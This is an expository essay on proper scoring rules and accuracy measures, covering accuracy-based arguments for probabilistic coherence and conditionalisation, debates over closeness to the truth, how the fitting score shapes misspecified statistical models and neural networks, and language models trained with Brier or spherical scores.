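Take the forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 and is about to look at a barometer. The forecaster gives a falling barometer probability 0.6, and expects rain with probability 0.9 if it is falling and 0.4 if it is not. A plan specifies a credence in rain for each reading, and its expected score is

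0.6 × (expected score of the first credence, if rain has probability 0.9) + 0.4 × (expected score of the second, if rain has probability 0.4).

Under every strictly proper score, the best credence is 0.9 in the first part and 0.4 in the second, as conditionalisation requires. Only the size of the benefit from looking at the barometer depends on the score. Looking at it reduces the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15 and the expected log score from 0.611 to 0.464.

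The argument applies to coherent people who know in advance what they might learn. It shows which plan they should make, but showing that they should carry it out requires a further argument.

### Different measures, different improvements

The argument for conditionalisation supports the same plan under every measure of accuracy. The dominance theorem shows only that, under each measure, some alternative is better than the incoherent person's beliefs, and the alternative may differ between measures. Aaron Bronfman raised this objection in unpublished work. If no single alternative is better under every legitimate measure, it is less clear that the incoherent person has made a mistake.

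In the example with credences of 0.2 and 0.6, a coherent person with credence p in A has a total Brier score of 2(1 − p)² if A is true and 2p² if it is false. Both are below the incoherent person's scores of 1.00 and 0.20 when p is between about 0.293 and 0.316. If we add up the log scores of the two credences instead, the incoherent person scores 2.526 if A is true and 0.734 if it is false. The coherent person scores −2 log p and −2 log(1 − p), and both are lower when p is between about 0.283 and 0.307. The ranges differ, but both include 0.30.

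This happens because both scores share two properties. First, they treat truth and falsity alike, so a credence of 0.6 in not-A incurs the same loss as a credence of 0.4 in A. In effect, the person has two credences in A, 0.2 and 0.4. Second, on a graph of loss against credence, both scores curve upwards like a bowl, whether A is true or false. Two credences of 0.3 therefore have a lower total loss than one of 0.2 and one of 0.4. Averaging in this way improves any incoherent pair of credences in a proposition and its negation, under every score with these two properties.

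The spherical score is also strictly proper, but its graph does not curve upwards everywhere. The table includes this score and an example from Pettigrew's *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018), in which someone has credence 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A.

| Score | Coherent credences in A that dominate 0.2 and 0.6 | Coherent credences in A that dominate 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
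| Brier | 0.293 to 0.316 | 0.842 to 0.851 |
| Log | 0.283 to 0.307 | 0.849 to 0.859 |
| Spherical | 0.303 to 0.325 | 0.839 to 0.848 |

In the first example, 0.30 does not dominate under the spherical score, but 0.305 dominates under all three scores. In Pettigrew's example, the log and spherical ranges do not overlap, so no coherent alternative dominates under both scores, and he reports that no incoherent alternative does either.

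The objection therefore requires at least two legitimate measures with no improvement in common. Weighting accuracy about A and not-A unequally can produce such measures without the spherical score. If accuracy about A counts nine times as much as accuracy about not-A, the Brier range in the first example becomes 0.218 to 0.228, well away from the equal-weight range.

Pettigrew considers three ways to understand the claim that many measures are legitimate, and thinks that the argument for coherence fails on each:

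- One measure is correct, but we cannot know which. A person unsure between the log and spherical scores must then consider four cases, since A may be true or false and either score may be correct. In his example, no alternative is better in all four.
- The concept of accuracy is too vague to select one measure, so one set of credences is more accurate than another only if all the measures agree. No alternative then counts as more accurate in both cases.
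- Each person may choose a measure. The argument works for anyone who has chosen, but Pettigrew thinks it should be permissible to value accuracy without choosing.

He solves this by allowing only one measure. He requires regret to be symmetric, as Selten's neutrality axiom does, and together with his other conditions this leaves only the Brier score. Symmetry alone would not be enough, because Brier scores with unequal weights also have symmetric regret.

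Joyce replies that the objection wrongly assumes that people with dominated credences should move to one of the sets that dominate theirs. An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson supports him by showing that dominance can reveal a fault in someone's credences without showing how to correct it. In the example, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The coherent credences in heads that dominate under the Brier score run from about 0.53 to 0.57, so all of them contradict the known chance. The sensible correction is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3, although the new credences would be less accurate than the old ones if the coin landed tails.

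Pettigrew also rejects the assumption, but says that his version of the objection does not depend on it. He concedes that Joyce's approach probably succeeds on the first reading, where one measure is correct but we don't know which. We would then know that some alternative is better supported whatever the evidence, even if we could not identify it.

Another solution is to combine the measures. A weighted sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper, so the dominance theorem applies to it. With equal weights on the log and spherical scores, a credence of 0.848 in A dominates the pair in Pettigrew's example. But this helps only people willing to say how much of one kind of accuracy they would trade for another.

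The differences in score can also be very small. In that example, moving to 0.8475 dominates under the spherical score. Under the log score, it loses 0.002 if A is true and gains 0.15 if A is false. Few people would refuse this exchange, but the argument can't rest on the gain being much larger than the loss, because it was meant to rely on dominance alone.

### Closeness to the truth

The second dispute is over whether measures of accuracy should account for how close false possibilities are to the truth. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis began with an example where the Brier score seems to penalise learning. A person gives three hypotheses credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the first is true. The person then learns that the third is false and conditionalises, which changes the credences to 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The log score of the true hypothesis improves from 1.39 to 1.10, but the Brier score worsens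 from 0.875 to 0.889. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the Brier score does not measure accuracy properly, because eliminating a false hypothesis should be an improvement.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that true evidence can be misleading. In his example, A, B and C are all true. Someone gives credence 0.8 to the hypothesis that only A is false and 0.19 to the hypothesis that only A is true. Learning that A is true raises their credence in A from 0.2 to 1, but their credences in B and C both fall from about 0.81 to 0.03, because the evidence eliminates a false hypothesis that was right about B and C. The log score of the complete true hypothesis still improves, and Dunn counts this against the log score. He recommends scores that weight individual propositions.

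In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that no such weighting will work if the score is proper. Suppose that tomorrow will be hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" are each wrong about one thing, while "cold and dry" is wrong about two. Part of Oddie's Proximity principle says that people never become less accurate by moving all their credence to the possibility closest to the truth among those they take seriously. Certainty that it will be hot and dry must therefore be at least as accurate as an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy".

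Proper scores tend to give the opposite result. If we add the Brier scores for "hot" and "rainy", the person who is certain loses 0 + 1 = 1, while the person who splits their credence loses ¼ + ¼ = ½. Other proper scores behave similarly if they treat truth and falsity alike and have a maximum loss of 1. Someone who believes a proposition to degree ½ could report 0 and expect to lose ½. Under a proper score, they can't expect to lose more than that by reporting ½, and Oddie shows that they must expect to lose less. The total loss from two half-errors is therefore smaller than the loss from one complete error.

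There are 15 complete and partial answers to the weather question, and someone could weight them differently. Oddie proves that the conflict remains if the weights are fixed and treat similarly placed answers alike, and also if answers closer to the truth get more weight. Allowing infinite losses does not remove the conflict. But Oddie assumes throughout that total inaccuracy is a weighted sum over propositions, and leaves open whether a strictly proper score of another kind could satisfy Proximity.

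A strictly proper score can satisfy Oddie's principle in his own weather example. If the four possibilities are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the energy score gives a loss of 1 to the person who is certain and about 0.65 to the person who splits, so it also favours splitting. A modified score does not subtract half the forecast's own spread when the forecast gave the truth probability zero, so both people score 1. This change increases the loss only for outcomes to which the forecaster gave probability zero, so honest forecasters still expect the same score and dishonest ones never expect a better score than before. The modified score is strictly proper, and checking the remaining cases shows that it satisfies the whole principle.

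So Proximity conflicts with propriety only when combined with Oddie's other conditions. But the new score can't simply replace the Brier score in the argument for coherence, because the usual dominance theorem assumes a continuous measure and the new score jumps when the probability of the truth reaches zero.

*Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield 2022) questions the principle itself. Someone can value both closeness to the truth and spreading credence evenly among false possibilities. Valuing closeness requires only that the closer forecast wins when other things are equal. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.3 to "hot and rainy", which is true, 0.5 to "hot and dry", and 0.1 to each of the other two possibilities. A second forecaster gives the same credences, except that those for "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" are swapped. The Brier scores for "hot" and "rainy" add up to 0.40 for the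 first forecaster and 0.72 for the second. Schoenfield proves that the closer forecast wins all swaps of this kind, in which the possibility further from the truth is wrong about everything the closer one is wrong about, and about at least one more thing.

For quantities, she gives weight to propositions of the form "there are at most x planets". With the Brier score, this produces the ranked probability score, one of the distance-sensitive scores described earlier. This score does not always favour the closer forecast. If there are three planets, a forecast of 0.8 on one planet and 0.2 on two scores 1.64. Moving the 0.2 from two planets to five puts it further from the truth but improves the score to 1.36, because the forecast's errors are now on both sides of the true number.

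The average distance to the truth avoids this result, but it is an improper score. Schoenfield imagines someone whose evidence supports credence 0.9 in there being eight planets and 0.1 in there being one. Under the average distance, this person expects to do better by moving the 0.1 from one planet to seven planets, although the evidence has ruled out seven. If caring about closeness means caring only about closeness and the probability assigned to the truth, it gives people a reason to ignore their evidence. This seems a stronger objection to Proximity than the preference for even spreading is to proper scores.

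Closeness also depends on which questions matter. If 15 guests are coming, a host counting chairs should treat an estimate of 14 as closer than 13. A host planning a game played in pairs should treat 13 as closer, because 13 and 15 are both odd. One natural choice of propositions gives equal weight to every range without gaps, such as "between five and eight planets". Schoenfield shows that this choice makes some forecasts equally accurate although one is clearly closer to the truth. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) continues to defend a unified approach to the two kinds of accuracy.

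### How much each error matters

Ben Levinstein argues that a measure of accuracy expresses how much different errors matter. He builds on Schervish's theorem, in which a score adds up the losses of clients with different thresholds for acting. On this view, a credence is inaccurate to the extent that it leads to bad decisions. Schoenfield uses his result to explain why it is valuable to spread credence evenly over false propositions. If someone may have to bet on a false proposition and all odds are equally likely, a credence of x in it has an expected loss of x²/2. Credences of 0.5 in each of two false propositions have a total expected loss of 0.25, while credences of 1 and 0 have a total of 0.5. If extreme odds are more common, a different proper score gives the expected loss.

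This makes it less surprising that there are several measures, since people face different decisions. But a proper score can't capture every difference in importance because, as Levinstein points out, the importance of a proposition can depend on how things turn out. Whether I am right about someone's well-being matters greatly if I meet them and fall in love with them, and very little if I never meet them. Levinstein shows that when the weights depend on the state of the world, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument for coherence fails. For example, if errors about rain matter twice as much on wet days, the best credence in rain is higher than the evidence supports, just as the best report was too high when a client scored every wet day but only half of the dry ones.

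Pettigrew responds to the variety of measures by privileging one, the Brier score. This answers Bronfman's objection, but it requires everyone to treat a mistake of 0.01 the same near certainty as near even odds. It also requires them to care equally about every proposition, which few people do.

Another response is to let people choose their own measure of accuracy. This makes little difference to someone who already has coherent credences, because under every strictly proper score they should keep those credences until they learn something. The choice matters more for outright belief, where a person either believes a proposition or suspends judgment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence supports a credence of 0.65. Someone who scores a true belief as +1 and a false one as −2 should believe only above 2/3, and so suspends judgment. Someone who scores them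 as +2 and −3 should believe above 3/5, and so believes. Both are rational, even though they have the same evidence and the same credence.

The most cautious response is to accept only conclusions that hold under every strictly proper measure. Under all of them, coherent people should plan to conditionalise, and someone who knows the chance of an event and nothing else relevant should adopt it as their credence. If someone knows only that the chance is at most 0.2, a credence of 0.3 is too high under every measure, because 0.2 has a lower expected loss whatever the chance is. This argument does not choose among credences from 0 to 0.2. A person with no view about which chances in that range are more likely can still minimise the largest possible regret, but the credence that does so depends on the measure, as it did for the forecaster who would say only that the chance of rain was in this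 range.

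## What a restricted model reports under each score

A person can hold any credence, but a statistical model can produce only the distributions in its family. Fitting a normal model, for example, always gives a normal distribution, whatever the data look like.

As the sample grows, the average score that the modeller minimises approaches S(P_θ, Q), the expected score of the family member P_θ when the true distribution is Q. This equals the expected score of Q itself plus the regret of P_θ. Only the regret depends on θ, so the fitted model approaches the member with the least regret.

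### When the family contains the truth

If Q is in the family, it is the only member with zero regret, so the estimates from all strictly proper scores converge to it as the data grow, a property statisticians call consistency. The estimates differ only in efficiency, which is how closely they cluster around the right value for a given amount of data.

*Minimum scoring rule inference* gives the general formula. With n observations and one parameter, the estimate has a variance of about

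J / (nK²).

J is the variance across observations of the score's slope with respect to θ, and K is the score's average curvature. A score gives precise estimates if its slope varies little across observations and its average has a sharp minimum. For the log score in a correct model, J equals K, and the estimates then have the smallest variance achievable in large samples.

The loss from using another score can be modest. If the data are normal, the CRPS needs about 5 per cent more observations than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean with the same precision, and about 24 per cent more to estimate the standard deviation. These figures hold for large samples, and there are further differences in small ones.

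### One wrong model fitted twice

Suppose that the daily change in a river's level follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm on 95 per cent of days, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 cm on the other 5 per cent, when there are storms upstream. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. The modeller uses a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and has unlimited data for choosing s.

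The expected log score of this model, apart from a constant, is

log s + E[y²] / (2s²).

Its slope in s is 1/s − E[y²]/s³, which is zero when s² = E[y²]. The average squared change, E[y²], is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so s is about 2.44.

For the CRPS, the formula with average distances is the convenient one. The distance between a draw from the model and an outcome is the size of a normal variable with variance s² + 1 on ordinary days and s² + 100 on storm days. The distance between two draws from the model has variance 2s² in the same sense. A normal variable with mean zero and variance v has average size √(2v/π), so the expected CRPS is

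√(2/π) × [0.95√(s² + 1) + 0.05√(s² + 100) − s/√2].

Setting the slope to zero gives

0.95s/√(s² + 1) + 0.05s/√(s² + 100) = 1/√2.

At s = 1.096, the two terms on the left are 0.702 and 0.005, which add up to the required 0.707. The CRPS fit therefore gives s ≈ 1.10.

The storm days explain the gap. Under the log score, an observation's pull on s grows with its square, so a change of 20 cm pulls about four times as hard as one of 10 cm. Under the CRPS the pull has an upper limit, and changes of 10 cm and 20 cm both practically reach it. The storm days, which are 5 per cent of the total, can therefore raise s only slightly above 1, the value that suits the other 95 per cent.

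Some other strictly proper scores lead to a different s: about 1.46 for the scaled CRPS, 1.04 for the quadratic score and 1.01 for the spherical score. The Hyvärinen score leads to the same s as the log score, because for this family both depend on the data only through the average squared change.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CRPS (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.67 | 0.904 |
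| Normal, s = 2.44 (log fit) | 2.31 | 1.033 |
| Normal, s = 1.10 (CRPS fit) | 3.49 | 0.908 |

Both scores put the true distribution first, but they disagree about which normal distribution comes second.

### What users learn from the two fits

| | Truth | Log fit | CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.44 cm | 2.44 cm | 1.10 cm |
| Half of all changes are smaller than | 0.71 cm | 1.65 cm | 0.74 cm |
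| Chance of a change above 2 cm, up or down | 8.5% | 41% | 6.8% |
| Chance of a change above 5 cm | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0005% |
| Chance of a change above 10 cm | 1.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

A ferry operator who wants to know what an ordinary day looks like should use the CRPS fit. The log fit predicts a change of more than 2 cm on two days in five, but this happens on fewer than one in eleven. A flood manager who worries about changes above 5 cm needs the log fit, because the CRPS fit gives such a change a probability of about 1 in 200,000 per day, when it happens about every 32 days. The log fit is close to the truth at 5 cm but understates the risk by a factor of nearly 400 at 10 cm, so it is not a reliable guide to extremes in general.

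Both modellers reported honestly. Each used a strictly proper score and found the best normal distribution by that score, but the two distributions get different features of the river right.

The log fit gets the mean and variance right. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the log score of a normal forecast is equivalent to a score that depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance, and that this score remains proper for distributions that are not normal. A modeller who fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood has therefore asked for the true mean and variance, even if they meant to ask for the whole distribution. The 1.10 from the CRPS fit is the solution of the equation above, and has no common name like "mean" or "variance".

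Statisticians disagree about the value of such a best-fitting parameter, which they call pseudo-true. The theory for maximum likelihood goes back to Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the parameter "not a consolation prize" but what the procedure is really estimating. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) quotes Hansen and Lee's more sceptical view that such values are hard to interpret in economic terms, so inferences about them are of limited interest. The river example supports both views. The log fit estimates the variance of the river's changes, which is useful, but the 2.44 cm it gives does not describe the spread of an ordinary day.

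The usual margins of error also fail when the model is wrong. With 1,000 days of data, the normal model implies a standard error of about 0.27 for the variance estimate. The actual figure is 1.21, because a few storm days dominate the estimate. *The Statistical Compass* recommends the "sandwich" formula here, which is the J/(nK²) given earlier, with J and K estimated from the data instead of from the model.

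The CRPS is often recommended when the model may be wrong. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) cites earlier work in which it was often more robust than the log score and could give sharper and better calibrated forecasts. In the river example, the CRPS fit is better calibrated in the middle of the distribution. Its interval that should contain half of the changes contains 52 per cent of them, compared with 86 per cent for the log fit. The log fit is closer for the interval that should contain 99 per cent, with 97.4 per cent compared with 95.7 per cent for the CRPS fit.

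### A single probability for every day

A wrong model does not always make the scores disagree. Suppose that it rains on 10 per cent of summer days and 60 per cent of winter days, that the seasons are equally long, and that the model must give the same probability p every day. The model is plainly wrong, because the chance of rain depends on the season. Its expected score over the year is

½[0.1 S(p, 1) + 0.9 S(p, 0)] + ½[0.6 S(p, 1) + 0.4 S(p, 0)] = 0.35 S(p, 1) + 0.65 S(p, 0).

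The right-hand side is the expected score of a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.35. Under every strictly proper score, this expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports 0.35, so the best constant is 0.35 for all of them. For a finite record, the same algebra gives the observed frequency of rain.

This is possible because a yes-or-no event has only two losses, so averaging over different days leaves only the overall frequency. The constant p can also take any value, so the family contains the best forecast available to someone who ignores the season. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general principle that, for a given set of predictors, a strictly proper score is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution of the outcome given those predictors. Leaving out a predictor therefore doesn't make the best forecast depend on which strictly proper score is used, as long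 as the model can express the best forecast based on the remaining predictors. The river model also makes the same forecast every day, but it can't take the shape of the best constant forecast.

The two scores favor different forecasts when the rain model assumes the wrong ratio between the seasons. For example, the model might give summer days a probability θ and winter days 2θ, although rain is really six times as common in winter. The Brier score is lowest at θ = 0.26, which gives forecasts of 0.26 and 0.52. The log score is lowest at θ = 0.25, which gives 0.25 and 0.50. The difference is small, but it changes some clients' decisions. A client who protects against rain when its probability exceeds 0.51 should protect in winter, but does so only with the Brier fit. With a threshold of 0.255, a client should not protect in summer, but the Brier fit leads them to do so and the log fit does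 not.

### Probabilities that depend on a predictor

The season model has the same structure as the models that economists use to forecast recessions or defaults. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, studied how far the choice of score matters there. Their model is a logit with one slope,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

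where x is a predictor. They prove that the estimated θ converges to the value that is best under the score used for fitting, including when observations are correlated over time, as economic data usually are.

They then computed this limiting slope from a million simulated observations for four wrong models and six strictly proper scores. Two of the scores are asymmetric. In terms of Schervish's clients, the first weights a client with threshold t by 1/t, which gives more weight to low thresholds, and the second by 1/(1 − t), which gives more weight to high ones.

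| Limiting slope | Log | Brier | Spherical | Boosting | Asymmetric, low thresholds | Asymmetric, high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Case 2 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| Case 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Case 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

In case 1 the choice of score makes practically no difference, even though the model leaves out a cubic term. The predictor is distributed symmetrically around zero, and in both the truth and the model, the probability at −x is one minus the probability at x. Elliott and colleagues prove that, under this symmetry, moving from the log score towards the first asymmetric score leaves the slope unchanged exactly when the model's overestimates and underestimates, suitably weighted, cancel on each side of zero. They consider these conditions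 unlikely in practice.

Case 2 breaks the symmetry of the true probability, and only the asymmetric scores give a clearly different slope. Case 3 shifts the predictor so that most of its values are positive, and all six scores give different results. Case 4 breaks both symmetries. The true probability depends on the square root of x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 10, but the model uses x itself, so its predicted probability rises too slowly at first and too far later on.

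The next table shows what the slopes in case 4 mean for users. A decision counts as wrong if the client would have acted differently on the true probability.

| | Probability at x = 2 | Probability at x = 10 | Wrong decisions, threshold 0.75 | Wrong decisions, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.80 | 0.959 | – | – |
| Log fit | 0.70 | 0.987 | 13% | 3% |
| Brier fit | 0.76 | 0.997 | 7% | 10% |
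| Spherical fit | 0.79 | 0.998 | 5% | 14% |

The log score heavily penalizes near-certainty when the event fails to occur, so its fit has a low slope and larger errors at x = 2. The spherical score penalizes near-certainty less, so its fit has a steeper slope and smaller errors at x = 2. This is consistent with Machete's finding that the log score favours errors towards caution and the spherical score favours errors towards confidence. The log fit is best for clients with a threshold of 0.9, and the spherical fit is best for clients with a threshold of 0.75, so a public forecaster who chooses either score favours one group of clients over the other.

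Elliott and colleagues use this result to qualify a standard argument for issuing distributions. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano, among others, hold that a predictive distribution is better than a point forecast because users can derive from it the best point forecast for any loss. Elliott and colleagues accept the argument in many situations but deny that it makes distributions "loss function independent". A user can apply any loss to a finished distribution, but if the model was wrong, which parts of the distribution are accurate depends on the loss used to fit it.

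### Choosing the score for one target

A user who wants only one feature of the distribution can sometimes fit the model with a score that emphasises that feature. But some features, such as the variance, have no proper score of their own. To estimate the variance, a modeller can score the mean and the average square separately, fit the model with a weighted sum of the two scores, and calculate the variance from the fitted model. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, asked how the weights affect the answer.

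The weights make no difference if the family can match both features at once. A normal distribution with a free mean and a free variance can always do so. Hu and Kash therefore studied families with one parameter too few. Take rainfall with a mean of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 5 mm, so that the variance is 25 and the average square is 125. An exponential distribution with mean θ always has variance θ² and average square 2θ². With squared error as the score for each feature, the fit minimises

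c₁(θ − 10)² + c₂(2θ² − 125)².

If all the weight is on the mean, θ is 10 and the model's variance is 100. If all the weight is on the average square, θ falls to 7.9 and the variance to 62.5. Other weights give results in between. A user interested in the variance does best to put all the weight on the average square, but the model's variance will still be two and a half times the true variance, and its mean will be about 2 mm too low.

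Hu and Kash found this pattern in nearly all their simulations. They drew samples of 1,000 from normal distributions and fitted Poisson, exponential, binomial and other one-parameter families. As they raised a weight, the estimated variance always moved in one direction. The best weight was usually zero or infinite, so weighting both features equally was often not the best choice.

Part of the explanation is the general fact that raising the weight on one feature never worsens the fit's score for that feature, because otherwise the old fit would still be better under the new weights. If the score also improves with every step towards the true value, and the fits all lie on the same side of that value, the feature moves steadily towards the truth. The target also moves steadily if it only rises, or only falls, along the path of the fits.

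For two features, Hu and Kash turn this into a test that a modeller can apply before fitting. The test uses a graph with the mean on the horizontal axis and the average square on the vertical axis. The exponential family is a curve on this graph with slope 4θ. Distributions with a given variance form another curve, with slope 2θ at the same mean. If both slopes always have the same sign, all the weight belongs on the average square when the family's curve is always steeper, as here, and on the mean when it is always less steep. If one curve rises and the other falls, the best weight is somewhere in between. The test assumes smooth curves that never turn back, and scores that improve with every step towards the truth.

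The binomial family with ten trials shows why the assumptions matter. Its variance rises with the probability of success up to one half and then falls, and the effect of each weight at a success probability of 0.1 is the opposite of its effect at 0.9. With three features, the theory covers only the fully linear case, although simulations for skewness mostly showed the same pattern. Hu and Kash varied only the weights, not the score for each feature, and they do not say how to calculate the best weight when it is neither zero nor infinite.

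### Whether a richer family is the answer

A statistician may object that the fault in all these examples lies with the model, not the score. The river modeller should use a mixture of two normal distributions, with free standard deviations and a free proportion of storm days. This family contains the true distribution, so every strictly proper score would recover it. Similarly, a rain model with separate probabilities for summer and winter gives 0.1 and 0.6 under every strictly proper score, and a gamma distribution with two free parameters could match both the mean and the variance of the rainfall.

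This is good advice whenever the modeller knows what is missing, but the extra flexibility has to be of the right kind. Giving the river model a free mean would change nothing, because the mean is already correct. Elliott and colleagues add that in most applications, especially those without a theory behind them, it is hard to assume that any particular family contains the truth.

The score also affects whether the modeller notices that something is missing. Replacing the log fit with the true distribution improves the expected log score from 2.31 to 1.67, which is hard to overlook. Replacing the CRPS fit with the true distribution improves the expected CRPS only from 0.908 to 0.904. A modeller who judges the CRPS fit by its CRPS would think it nearly perfect, although the fit understates the chance of a change above 5 cm by a factor of about 6,000.

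Even a very flexible family doesn't fully remove this difficulty. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that, under weak conditions on the score, every distribution has alternatives with arbitrarily small regret that behave differently in the far tails. Suppose, for example, that the river had no storm days and followed N(0, 1). A forecast that moves one millionth of its probability to N(0, 100) has a log regret of at most about a millionth of a nat, and its CRPS regret is smaller still. Yet it gives a change above 10 cm a chance of about 3 in 10 million, when the true chance is less than 1 in 10²². This difference matters greatly to a user who has to insure against such a change, but a good average score is almost no evidence about which forecast to believe.

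## How the training score shapes a model fitted to limited data

Given unlimited data, the mixture of two normal distributions would recover the river's true distribution under every strictly proper score. Large neural networks can approximate many more distributions than that mixture can. Even so, networks with the same structure and training data can produce clearly different forecasts when trained with different strictly proper scores, and limited data only partly explains the differences.

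### What complete flexibility would do

A shortage of data alone does not make different scores produce different fitted models. When a model had to give the same probability of rain every day, all strictly proper scores led to the observed frequency of rain. In a short record, that frequency may be far from the true probability, but the error is the same under all of these scores.

A completely flexible model stops being useful once there are predictors. If the record also contains each day's temperature, pressure and wind, no two days are exactly alike, and the model can treat each day as a separate case with a single outcome. The best forecast for a recorded day is still the same under every strictly proper score, but it now gives probability 1 to what happened. A model fitted this way has memorised the record and is useless for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

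Modellers therefore constrain their models by fixing the shape of the distribution, requiring similar forecasts for similar days, penalising large weights in the network, or stopping training before the fit is complete. A model constrained in any of these ways can't fit every observation perfectly, and the training score determines which observations get priority.

### How strongly each observation pulls

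Most networks learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how the score of each observation would change if the model's parameters moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average. The size of this slope is the observation's pull. For a normal forecast with standard deviation 1, an observation pulls on the forecast's mean as follows:

| Distance of the observation from the mean | Log score | CRPS | Quadratic score |
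|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | practically 0 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the log score, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, so one extreme observation can outweigh many ordinary ones. Under the CRPS, the pull levels off at 1, and under the quadratic score it falls toward zero.

Some networks output quantiles instead of a mean and a spread. The CRPS is twice the average, over all levels τ, of a loss on the τ-quantile. The slope of this loss with respect to the quantile is 1 − τ if the outcome falls below the quantile and −τ if it falls above. Training therefore raises the 0.9 quantile with a weight of 0.9 for each outcome above it, however far above the outcome is, and lowers it with a weight of 0.1 for each outcome below. These effects cancel when nine outcomes fall below the quantile for every one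 above.

Landsgesell and Knoll (2026) conclude in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that observations in low-density regions cause disproportionately large updates under the log score. They point out that the slope of the log score with respect to the density f(y) at the outcome is −1/f(y), which grows without limit in magnitude as the density approaches zero, whereas the slope of the CRPS is bounded.

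How far this holds depends on what the network outputs. Many networks output log-odds, which a further formula turns into probabilities. If p is the forecast probability of rain and it does rain, the pull on the log-odds is 1 − p under the log score and 2p(1 − p)² under the Brier score:

| Forecast probability of rain before a wet day | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
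| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The log score's gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the Brier score's gradient almost vanishes on the days when the forecast was most wrong. A network trained with the Brier score is therefore slow to learn from events it had treated as nearly impossible.

### Sampling error, limited capacity and early stopping

These unequal pulls can make two fitted models differ for three separate reasons, which respond differently to more data.

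One is sampling error. Suppose a modeller fits a normal distribution to 100 observations drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 0.07 with the log score and about 0.08 with the CRPS, in line with the 24 per cent difference in efficiency mentioned earlier. The two estimates typically differ by only 0.035. With 10,000 observations, both errors and the difference between the estimates are ten times smaller.

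Sampling error can also make it unwise to train with the score that will be used for evaluation. In this example, a modeller whose forecasts will be judged by the CRPS does better to fit the standard deviation with the log score. The CRPS regret from a small error in the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square of that error, and fitting with the CRPS would make this part of the expected regret 24 per cent larger. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal, the sample median has only half the variance of the sample mean in large samples. A modeller who will be judged by squared error then does better to minimise absolute error in training.

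More data do not remove the limits of a model's capacity. The river modeller who could use only a single normal distribution got very different spreads from the log score and the CRPS, even with unlimited observations. A neural network can have the same limitation if its output must be, say, a normal distribution, even if it computes the mean and spread in a complicated way.

Early stopping can make a model's forecasts depend on the training score even when the model could express the truth and the data are plentiful. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 on unsettled days, when the right figure is 0.6, and 0.01 on settled days, when the right figure is 0.05. The two kinds of day are equally common, and the model fits a separate log-odds parameter to each. Gradient descent with small steps eventually reaches the right figures under either score. But if the modeller stops as soon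 as the forecast for unsettled days reaches 0.59, the forecast for settled days will have risen from 0.01 to 0.014 under the log score and only to 0.0102 under the Brier score.

### Language models trained with other scores

A language model gives a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so the log score of the text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens. The Brier and spherical scores of a whole text would require a sum over every possible text, and with V possible tokens there are V^T texts of length T.

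Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoided this sum in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* by scoring each next-token distribution separately and adding the scores. The total is strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gives every text the right probability. It is not, however, the Brier score of the text.

"Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules" reports that replacing the log score with the Brier or spherical score, without adjusting any other setting, substantially improved the text generated by translation and summarisation models. The gains extended to two larger open models from 2023, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were fine-tuned (trained further) on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers.

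The tests measured the quality of the text, not the accuracy of the probabilities. For translation, Shao and colleagues used beam search, which looks for high-probability text, and compared the result with a human translation. A model can do better on such a test by ranking the best continuation first more often, even if its probabilities for the alternatives get worse. The experiments therefore show that training with another proper score can be useful, but not that it gives a more accurate predictive distribution.

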